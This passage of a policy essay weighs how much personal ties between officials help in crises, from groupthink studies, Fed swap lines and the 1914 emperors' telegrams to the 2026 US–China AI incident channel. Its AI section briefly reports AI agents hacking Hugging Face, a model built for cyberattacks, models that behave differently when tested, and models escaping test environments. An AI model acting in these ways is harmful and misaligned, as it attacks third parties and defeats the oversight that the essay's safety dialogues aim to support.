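### Closeness or poor procedure?

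Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the tests of Janis's theory. Three of them separate the effect of closeness from the effect of how the group was run:

| Groups tested | Effect of closeness | Effect of leadership or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers in ten historical cases | Weak link with groupthink | Strong link between faulty organization or procedure and groupthink |
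| Groups of friends or strangers | None found | Groups with directive leaders suggested fewer solutions and used fewer facts |
| Groups that had or had not worked together on class projects | Members who had worked together held back fewer doubts | Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions |

The last result is the opposite of what Janis predicted. People may find it easier to tell a familiar colleague that a plan is bad, because they are less afraid of giving offense.

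Closeness may still do harm when procedure is poor. In one experiment, close-knit groups whose instructions limited discussion disagreed least. In another, close-knit groups with no proper procedure made the worst decisions, although this appeared only after the researchers reclassified the groups by how close members said they felt. By contrast, the jurors in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean showed no signs of groupthink, even though they worked under most of the conditions that Janis thought dangerous. The researchers who studied the case credited the jury's methodical procedure.

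The basis of the closeness may also matter. An analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between closeness and the quality of decisions. But it found signs that closeness made decisions worse in large groups when it was based on members liking one another rather than on commitment to the task. Crisis planners might therefore benefit more from joint exercises than from dinners together.

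Stress may also affect how well close-knit groups make decisions. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) told some groups that if they did badly, a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes. Close-knit groups under this threat made poor decisions, but they did better if they had an excuse for possible failure. Officials in a real crisis are under far more pressure and rarely have such an excuse.

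The evidence for groupthink is thin for such a famous theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. According to Aldag, a later experiment by Won-Woo Park supported only 2 of 23 predictions, and 7 results were significant in the wrong direction. About 1 test in 20 is significant by chance, so 2 successes are weak support, but the 7 reversals suggest that parts of the theory are wrong.

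The historical studies have problems too, because people who classify a past decision usually know that it failed and can adjust the facts to fit the theory. When one researcher found that Nixon's circle of 12 during Watergate was not close-knit, Janis replied that the real decision-making group was only 5 people, who were close-knit. In some experiments, researchers created closeness by telling strangers that they had compatible personalities, which is a poor substitute for years of friendship. The tests give more reason to worry about domineering leaders and careless procedure than about closeness, but given these weaknesses, they don't show that close ties between senior officials are harmless.

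Friends can also cooperate well on a bad idea, even without groupthink. Allen argues that the Fed's swap lines of the 1960s helped prop up a system of exchange rates that American monetary policy was undermining. Some European central banks had been skeptical from the start. The system eventually collapsed, and on this account cooperation among central bankers mainly delayed a change that had to come.

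### Swap lines and democratic legitimacy

In 2008, the Fed gave swap lines to 14 central banks and refused at least seven others. Sahasrabuddhe argues that such decisions deepen inequality between countries. Countries left out have to find dollars on worse terms. Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice chair, later said that choosing between countries put the Fed in an "uncomfortable" position.

The ranking persisted after the crisis. In 2020, the Fed's earlier partners had swap lines again, while many other central banks could only borrow dollars against US government bonds they already owned, which gave them much less. But that facility reached more countries than the swap lines had, so access became both wider and more clearly ranked.

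Sahasrabuddhe also sees a problem for democracy, because unelected officials decided in private whom to rescue, and their choices affected people in other countries who had no vote over them. She traces the secrecy to the 1920s, when central bankers sometimes traveled in disguise and under false names. But she accepts that privacy let officials discuss untested ideas without alarming markets, and she wants any reform to protect their emergency powers.

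Allen replies that the Fed could only improvise or do nothing. The IMF already offered a procedure with political approval, but it lent only a small fraction of what the Fed did in 2008. A new international body would probably be just as slow, because it too would have to consult its members. He also points out that the Fed consulted the State Department before setting up the lines, so elected leaders' appointees had some say.

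His point about speed is convincing for the autumn of 2008, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. The Fed could have lent just as fast and later published its reasons for refusing some countries. Personal ties may also have little to do with the problem. If officials who had never met had picked the same 14 central banks by economic size, the excluded countries would have been no better off and would still have had no vote.

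Sahasrabuddhe says that a lack of accountability and transparency has damaged public trust in central banks. This is plausible, but the conclusion to her book gives no polling figures. The deep recession and the government rescues of large banks could each have reduced trust even if the Fed had not lent abroad. To separate these causes, a pollster would have to ask the same people about central banks before and after they learned of the swap lines.

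### Safeguards that keep the speed

Keeping records takes almost no time. Geithner's calendar let researchers study his contacts, and a freedom of information request let Akin and colleagues compare what banks had asked for with what they got. Auditors of the bailout recorded that outsiders had inquired about applications from 56 firms, but the names stayed secret, so nobody outside could check whether those firms did better.

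Records and disclosure don't prevent favoritism on their own. American law already required firms to disclose lobbying and campaign donations, and Duchin and Sosyura still found that firms that spent more on them had an advantage. On January 27, 2009, the Treasury restricted contacts with lobbyists about bailout applications. Duchin and Sosyura's data provide little evidence on whether this worked, because the government had announced about 90 percent of the money in their sample before the end of 2008.

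Expecting to answer for a decision may change how people make it. In experiments by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, which Esser reviews, groups whose members expected to be held accountable shared influence more evenly and made better and less risky decisions. These groups also had more difficulty agreeing, which could be harmful in an emergency, and in a second experiment only groups of men showed similar benefits. Disclosure after the event avoids waiting for outside approval, but it may still make officials more hesitant.

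Someone outside the inner circle can also challenge a plan while there is still time to change it. Sheila Bair's objections to the bank debt guarantee in 2008 probably improved it, and the other officials had to listen because they needed her board's consent. An adviser whose only job is to raise objections would have had less influence.

The evidence for preserving speed is strongest for rules agreed beforehand. The Fed's first swap line of the financial crisis took months to arrange, while its permanent lines were available immediately in March 2020. Advance rules also let people debate calmly who should qualify, but they can make an unfair list last longer. The Fed's permanent lines, for example, went only to rich economies.

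Officials can be tempted to rely on friendships instead of rules. In 1996, Fed officials discussed ending an older set of standing swap lines. William McDonough, a senior official who spent about a tenth of his time at meetings in Basel, saw no need for a formal replacement. He argued that "what replaces the swap network is that personal relationship". The Fed dropped the old lines and had to negotiate new ones in 2001 and again in 2007. The present lines need renewal each year, so a future Fed chair who shared McDonough's view could let them lapse.

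## Hindsight and selection bias in accounts of personal ties

McDonough was not alone in trusting friendships in place of formal agreements. Karl Otto Pöhl, a former president of Germany's central bank, said that "close friendships, not financial resources" were the real strength of the Bank for International Settlements, as Sahasrabuddhe reports in the introduction to *Bankers' Trust*. Both men knew the subject well, but accounts that credit friendships with resolving a crisis can make them look more useful than they were, for three reasons. The people giving these accounts already know how the crisis ended, they tend to talk about crises that ended well, and the friendships were often their own.

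### How knowing the ending changes the story

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned them to five groups. One group was not told how the event ended. Each of the other four read that a different outcome had happened, so three of those four read a false outcome.

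Students who knew no outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21 percent. Those who believed that the British had won gave the British 57 percent, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas 38 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, across six versions of Fischhoff's experiment, students rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the outcome's odds.

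Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8, while those who knew no outcome rated it at 4.3. Fischhoff didn't study relationships, but people may judge them in the same way. Someone who knows a crisis ended peacefully may see a private dinner between the negotiators as a turning point, but might hardly have noticed it if war had followed.

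People can't easily set this knowledge aside. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people in a related study estimated the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A retired official who recalls having always known that a foreign colleague would keep a promise may be making the same mistake.

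Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a small effect (0.12) when they combined all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but this may be the same Brazilian experiment, since FORRT's summary of it is so similar.

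In a later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that researchers have found the bias in many experiments and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is therefore probably real, but nobody can say how much it distorts a particular interview. Fischhoff thinks helping people reconstruct their past perspective might reduce the bias. For example, interviewers could show a former governor memos from the first week of the crisis before asking about friendships.

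### Choosing crises by how they ended

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they turned out well or badly. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how this misleads researchers. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers, so many concluded that repressing labor helped economies grow. But they had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labor just as much.

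Geddes scored labor repression from 1 to 4 in a much larger set of developing countries and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent. Specialists on East Asia could therefore have found strong support for the theory without deliberately choosing successes, because the region's economies were growing unusually fast. Geddes adds that her simple test can't disprove the theory, since other differences between countries might hide a real effect.

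Someone who studies only crises that ended well can mistakenly credit friendships for the outcome. Senior officials who deal with one another for years usually become friends with some of their counterparts, so a researcher who looks for friendships in a successful negotiation will probably find them. Participants also have a reason to point them out. A central bank governor can claim some credit for a swap line by saying that it depended on trust rather than on the size of the economy. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* shows how far a participant's published account can depart from the record.

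Selection can also hide the benefits of ties. If two officials settle a dispute with one phone call, it may never become a crisis, so it won't appear in any list of crises. Researchers would need to start from a list of all the alarms and disputes between two governments, including those that didn't escalate. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney observe that debates about selection bias often get stuck on which cases researchers should compare. The choice of cases could determine whether personal ties appear to help at all.

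### How much a report of close ties should change a forecast

Suppose researchers studied good and bad outcomes equally. In an invented set of 100 crises, officials handled half well and half badly. Leaders report close ties in 80 percent of the well-handled crises and 70 percent of the badly handled ones:

| | Well handled | Badly handled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders report close ties | 40 | 35 | 75 |
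| Leaders report no close ties | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that leaders will handle a crisis well, given that they report close ties:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 53 percent

A forecaster who started at 50 percent should therefore move up by only about 3 points after learning that leaders report close ties. Such a report multiplies the odds of success by 80/70, or about 1.14, whatever the starting point, so a forecast of 20 percent would rise to 22 percent. Learning that leaders report no close ties should change the forecast more, from 50 to 40 percent, because fewer leaders report having none. Someone who read only about the 50 successes would see close ties in 80 percent of them and might think ties were almost essential.

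Even a rise of 3 points may be an overestimate. Leaders may actually have had close ties in 70 percent of both successes and failures. If a third of the leaders without close ties remembered a colleague as a friend after a success, the reported share for successes would rise to 80 percent. That would account for the whole difference in reported ties between successes and failures. If the reports were accurate, the gap between a 53 percent success rate with close ties and 40 percent without them would be large enough to interest a planner, but a confounder such as competence could still explain it.

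### The emperors' telegrams in July 1914

Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia are an obvious example of leaders who had close ties before a disaster. They were distant cousins by blood, and the tsar's wife was Wilhelm's first cousin. From July 29 to August 1, 1914, they exchanged ten telegrams in English, most of them signed "Willy" or "Nicky". Lupşor reprints them in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, had just declared war on Serbia, which Russia supported. Nicholas begged Wilhelm "in the name of our old friendship" to restrain the Austrians, but by August 1 Germany and Russia were at war.

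The telegrams' one effect was to delay Russia's general mobilization by about a day. On July 29, Nicholas ordered the whole Russian army to mobilize. That evening, a telegram arrived in which Wilhelm warned that Russian military measures would endanger his efforts to mediate. Within 20 minutes, Nicholas canceled the order and mobilized only against Austria-Hungary, according to Žukas's *Cousins on the Brink* (2026). The next day, Foreign Minister Sergei Sazonov persuaded him to order general mobilization again.

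The direct exchange also damaged trust. Early on July 30, Nicholas mentioned that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier. Wilhelm concluded that Russia had been preparing for war while asking him to mediate. He wrote in the margin that the tsar had "simply tricked us" and that he must mobilize too.

Historians disagree about how personal the telegrams were. The German chancellor drafted at least the first of Wilhelm's, and Christopher Clark argues that officials on both sides checked and shaped the exchange. Fritz Fischer thought Wilhelm's telegrams were a performance meant to put the blame on Russia. Žukas cites the canceled order as evidence that the emperors retained some influence, but thinks Wilhelm had largely lost control of events by July 27. On that view, the tie gave each emperor quick access to someone who could no longer settle the crisis.

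A single success or failure can't show whether ties work. Writers can also be tempted to adjust their description of a tie to fit the outcome. In a 2018 draft, Benzell and Cooke write that the two emperors had grown to distrust each other after the death in 1901 of Queen Victoria, Wilhelm's grandmother. That may be true, but if peace had held, writers would probably cite the emperors' affectionate telegrams as proof that family ties help preserve peace.

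Benzell and Cooke's published study, *A Network of Thrones* (2021), tests royal ties much more thoroughly, using wars between Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. According to the draft, simple comparisons showed no consistent link between war and family ties through living relatives. But rulers often arranged marriages with families they expected to fight, which could hide any peaceful effect of those ties. So Benzell and Cooke looked at what happened when a relative who connected two rulers died of causes unrelated to politics, such as illness or childbirth.

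Wars between two rulers became more frequent and lasted longer after the death of a relative who connected them. If the rulers' only link was a marriage between their children, losing it raised the annual chance of war by 9.5 percentage points, according to AEA's *Family ties* (2021). That is a large increase, since the average pair of monarchies was at war in 4 percent of years. The deaths of close relatives who did not connect the two rulers had no such effect.

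This is some of the best evidence that personal ties between leaders can prevent war. But a princess at a foreign court could also be a hostage or a spy, and her children might inherit the throne, so the finding may be weak evidence about friendships between modern officials. By the 1910s, more than 95 percent of pairs of monarchs were connected through living relatives, by blood or marriage, so knowing that two rulers were connected would hardly have helped predict whether they would fight each other.

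### When one of the friends leaves

If a friendship matters, cooperation should change when one friend leaves office and everything else stays the same. In the 1920s, Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Fed, withdrew from a planned loan to Belgium after learning that Fernand Hautain, the governor of the Belgian central bank, had not told him the bank still lacked independence. After Louis Franck replaced Hautain in October 1926, Strong and his European counterparts quickly arranged a loan.

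Sahasrabuddhe quotes a letter in which Strong wrote at the time, "I haven't confidence in Hautain," so hindsight can't explain his distrust. But the change of governor doesn't isolate the effect of personal ties, because officials in Belgium and abroad wanted a successor whom the lenders would accept. Any lender might also have refused a borrower who withheld important information.

Strong's death in 1928, at 55, is a better test because nobody chose it to improve relations. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz thought it had serious consequences for policy. Sahasrabuddhe thinks it also damaged cooperation between central banks. She argues that political and economic conditions just before the crash of October 1929 were much the same as in 1927 and 1928, but the leadership had changed. She adds that cooperation led by New York and London slowed before the crash, so the Depression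 can't have caused the initial slowdown.

Allen doubts that Strong could have changed much in the 1930s. As the Depression set in, central bankers around the world who had defended the gold standard lost their reputations, and finance ministries took control of exchange rates. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington gained power over the New York Fed and restricted the foreign dealings of Strong's successor, George Harrison. Strong might have resisted the board better than Harrison did, but he could not have prevented the changes abroad.

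Both accounts could be partly right, since Strong's death may have slowed cooperation in 1929 and events may have overwhelmed central bankers after that. A historian could test this by comparing how New York's dealings with London changed after his death with how dealings changed between European central banks that kept the same leaders. If cooperation weakened equally everywhere, his death was probably not the cause. A decline only where Strong had been involved would mean that his death mattered, but perhaps because the Fed lost an unusually able leader rather than because Norman, governor of the Bank of England, lost a friend.

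### Designs that would do better

Sahasrabuddhe says that nobody can predict or measure trust between individuals in advance. She infers a lack of trust partly from central banks' failure to cooperate when economic conditions favored it. This makes her theory hard to test, because her judgment of whether trust existed depends partly on the outcome.

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by recording ties before a crisis, as the Iwanuma survey did by chance. Each year, they could give officials a list of their counterparts, ask how well they know each one and whom they would call in an emergency, and store the answers until after a crisis. This would require agencies willing to share sensitive information, and enough alarms over the years to compare. The records would prevent people from inventing friendships afterward, but better-connected officials might still be more senior or more competent,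 which could also explain why they handled a crisis better.

Random assignment to joint exercises would solve that problem. Researchers could draw lots to decide which pairs of agencies train together. Agencies in the other pairs would do the same exercise separately, so that both groups get equal practice. Months later, researchers would give every pair an unannounced test and measure how long each pair took to reach agreement.

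This would take many agencies. If agreement takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, researchers would need about 110 pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-minute improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. There are enough counties and hospitals for such a study, but not enough national governments. Even a clear result might not apply to rivals.

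Officials sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the state of relations, such as death, illness or a rotation scheduled long in advance. These departures can provide evidence where nobody would agree to an experiment. Researchers would need many such cases, and would need to know whom each official was close to. Comparing them with the departures of equally senior officials who had no close ties abroad would help separate the effect of losing a friend from the effect of losing an experienced colleague.

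Comparing matched crises is the best way to study rare events. Researchers would choose crises with similar stakes, warning time and official channels but different personal ties, without considering how they ended. Picking a few crises at random would not be enough, because very small random samples can be seriously unrepresentative (Seawright and Gerring 2008, *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*).

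The people who rate the ties should also not know how the crisis ended. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome when he asked them to, so researchers would have to give raters only documents written before the crisis was resolved. Obscure crises would suit this method best, since most raters would recognize July 1914 even if their file stopped on the evening Nicholas canceled his order.

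## US–China dialogues on AI and the incident channel agreed in 2026

American and Chinese scholars were discussing the risks of AI years before their governments agreed, in September 2026, to set up a channel for AI incidents. No AI crisis between the two countries has yet tested the relationships the scholars formed, so hindsight can't bias an assessment of them, but there is also no outcome to judge them by. So far, they could have influenced at most the agreement itself.

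### Who meets unofficially

In a track-two dialogue, scholars and former officials discuss policy without representing their governments. In track 1.5, serving officials also attend.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and Western countries. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The group met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, and it has published statements after its meetings. In Beijing, participants listed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice, they urged governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents.

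The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides at first. The two institutions have published papers by participants and, in 2024, a shared glossary of AI terms.

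Some participants also advise governments. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed the Beijing statement, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government. But people seem to move from government into the dialogues at least as often as the reverse. Sarah Beran, for example, became president of the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), a nonprofit that runs track-two dialogues, in November 2026 after a 23-year diplomatic career. She interviewed Kyle Chan of Brookings about that month's summit in NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). Former officials know how governments work and whom to call, but they lose contacts in office as their former colleagues leave.

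### Pugwash and Soviet arms control

The best precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists, including Americans, Soviets and one from China, attended the first, in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced the influence of such contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet documents and interviews.

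Scientists' ideas did reach Soviet leaders. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit either country. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and their 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, so the stations weren't needed.

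Evangelista also credits scientists with helping to change Soviet views on missile defense. In 1964, American scientists argued at a Pugwash conference in India that such defenses would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Kosygin was still defending missile defense when he met President Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting it. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their own system was expensive and unreliable, and the United States had begun building one too. The scientists may have given them an argument for a treaty they would have wanted anyway.

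Evangelista's explanation of when scientists succeed in influencing policy is especially relevant to China. He argues that outsiders find it harder to reach policymakers in a centralized state, but that policy can change quickly once they persuade someone close to the leader. In 1986, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange for American scientists to install monitoring equipment near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The United States, where scientists had to persuade many more people, continued testing.

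### From Geneva to the September agreement

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round under President Biden. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was already American policy.

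Official talks on AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a new round but announced few details, while *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalize it. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

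Bessent nevertheless became the main American official in the talks. On September 20, he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless, but the talks went ahead.

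Both governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They are nearly identical, but the next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

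The texts also use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

### Whether the channel is working

The main official statements since September describe the channel as a plan:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Status of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 | Bessent, after meeting He Lifeng | The United States has proposed it |
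| September 26 | American and Chinese summit texts | Both sides agree to establish it |
| November 10 | Bessent's speech in New York | The two sides expect to establish it |
| November 19 | Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit | Not mentioned |

In the November speech, Bessent said either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

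Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic safety measures. The Xinhua article mentions neither that agreement nor the exchange that both governments had promised for November. So there is no public confirmation that the channel has opened, although governments can open one without announcing it.

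As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The best clue is that the first AI dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). If the channel stays within those consultations, an alert might go first to economic officials, who would then have to find someone able to judge it. A trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. The two militaries are negotiating a separate agreement on crisis communication.

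It is also unclear which incidents would qualify for an alert or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House text.

Bessent's two descriptions could lead to different decisions. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the test Bessent described in September, the hack would have to threaten China's national security, and officials could reasonably doubt that it did. It would more easily fit his November description, a serious incident involving an American model.

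Open models, which anyone can download and change, are harder still. Suppose criminals in a third country modify a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank. China might not consider this an incident involving "its" model, and the Americans might learn of it first. If officials haven't settled how to treat such cases beforehand, they will have to argue about them during the attack.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that the two countries need named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. The record of earlier hotlines, including calls that Chinese officials did not answer, supports settling these details early but also suggests that doing so won't guarantee a reply.

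At a Brookings event in October, Chan suggested an easier start, in which the two governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already public, before negotiating what each must disclose (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Discussing the Hugging Face attack, for example, would reveal few secrets but show each side what the other considers serious. It would also let the people who might handle an alert meet before one arrives.

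### Did the unofficial dialogues help?

Participants in the unofficial dialogues proposed some of the same ideas before officials did. Those in Venice called for incident reporting two years before Bessent, and the Beijing statement, which insisted on human approval, came out before either leader spoke of human control in Shenzhen. But officials could have borrowed the old idea of warning a rival about accidents from nuclear diplomacy. No public document shows that Bessent or He took the incident-reporting proposal from a dialogue participant.

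The timing fits the two governments' interests better than it fits the influence of earlier relationships. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was already running in 2024, when the official talks stopped after one round, so it can't explain why they resumed in 2026. By then the danger had grown. Chow reports that concern rose in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities to carry out cyberattacks, in April 2026. The summit in Beijing followed in May, and the attack on Hugging Face came two months before the September agreement.

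Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators believe Washington sought the talks because it feared losing its lead in AI. That view suits Beijing, but it also explains the talks without giving scholars a role.

Trump and Xi's personal relationship is another possible cause. Bessent said that the two men had "forged a friendship" and that Trump had personally directed the start of the AI dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The leaders met three times in 2026, which gave their officials repeated deadlines. But regular summits between leaders who disliked each other would have created the same deadlines. The friendship also did not stop the United States from tightening its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.

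In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A channel that depends on the two leaders' friendship could fail when either leaves office, which is a good reason to assign it to government offices rather than to the leaders themselves while both men support it.

The unofficial dialogues may still have made the agreement easier to reach, for example by giving Chinese officials advisers who already understood the American proposal. To find out, researchers would need early drafts of the agreement and a record of whom officials consulted. The case for influence would be much stronger if the first drafts contained phrases from a dialogue's papers and the officials who wrote the drafts had read those papers.

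### Arguments for and against the dialogues

The disagreement over "super intelligence" shows why a shared vocabulary could be useful. Many researchers use the word for AI far more capable than any human, while the White House uses it for AI in general. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. A Chinese official who received an alert about a "super intelligence incident" might not know whether it concerned a faulty chatbot or something far more dangerous. A glossary can prevent this confusion, as long as the people who send and receive alerts use it.

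Dialogues also let people find out who on the other side understands a problem. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis occurs. An American official who receives a puzzling alert could ask a scholar who knows the Chinese experts what it probably means. The scholar could make a better guess than someone without those contacts, but could not give an official answer.

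Analysts disagree about how much the two countries must trust each other before they can cooperate. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that the talks would produce substantive results only after the two sides trusted each other. Sun thinks an alert system requires only that both countries recognize shared vulnerabilities. Sun is probably right about short warnings, because leaders who had never met used the Moscow–Washington hotline successfully in 1967. Chen's view fits better for harder subjects, such as military uses of AI, where each side would have to reveal more.

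The main argument against relying on unofficial dialogues is that their participants can't commit their governments to anything. Chan himself stressed at the Brookings event that official talks matter because they show that China's top leaders approve. American participants have a similar problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so a scholar who proposed binding international rules would get little support from the current administration.

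Critics can also object that the Chinese state influences who attends and what they say. A Chinese scholar who privately thinks a system is dangerous may be unable to say so to Americans. But if Evangelista is right, closeness to the state also gives such a scholar a chance to influence policy. American participants should therefore treat what they hear as a possible official message and assume officials will hear their replies.

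Information leaks are a more serious drawback. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended official talks partly because they let the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can reason the same way about Americans, and remarks like Chu's give them a reason to send cautious people who reveal little. Fear of leaks can also end an exchange. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on securing nuclear materials, but the program stopped after a congressional committee accused China of stealing weapons secrets.

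The safest subjects to discuss are those on which one side's mistake could hurt the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested at the Brookings event that experts compare methods for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, and for building test environments that models can't escape. Even these talks could reveal weaknesses in a country's models. But if an American method stopped a Chinese model from escaping onto the internet, Americans would benefit too.

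## How far the evidence applies to AI developers and governments

The company that built an AI model usually learns of a failure first, so two governments that have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents may have nothing to pass on. People who urge building relationships before transformative AI therefore want them between AI companies and regulators, between safety researchers and lawmakers, and between rival companies, as well as between diplomats.

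### Who is supposed to know whom

These relationships have different purposes. The Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues recommends emergency contacts between companies and governments mainly so that officials can find out how a system has failed. The blogger gabsherm hopes that during the short period when lawmakers want to act, they will take up a ready-made proposal from someone they already trust.

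In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged rival companies to cooperate in slowing AI development and strengthening safety measures. He wanted the US government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

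The earlier evidence supports some of these hopes better than others. An acquaintance in the right office may be enough to pass on a warning. Slowing down costs a company money, and its rivals may secretly carry on, so trust in the other company matters more than trust in the individual, as it did for the buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment. Even if a rival company's chief executive makes a believable promise, that person could be replaced within a month, as OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed.

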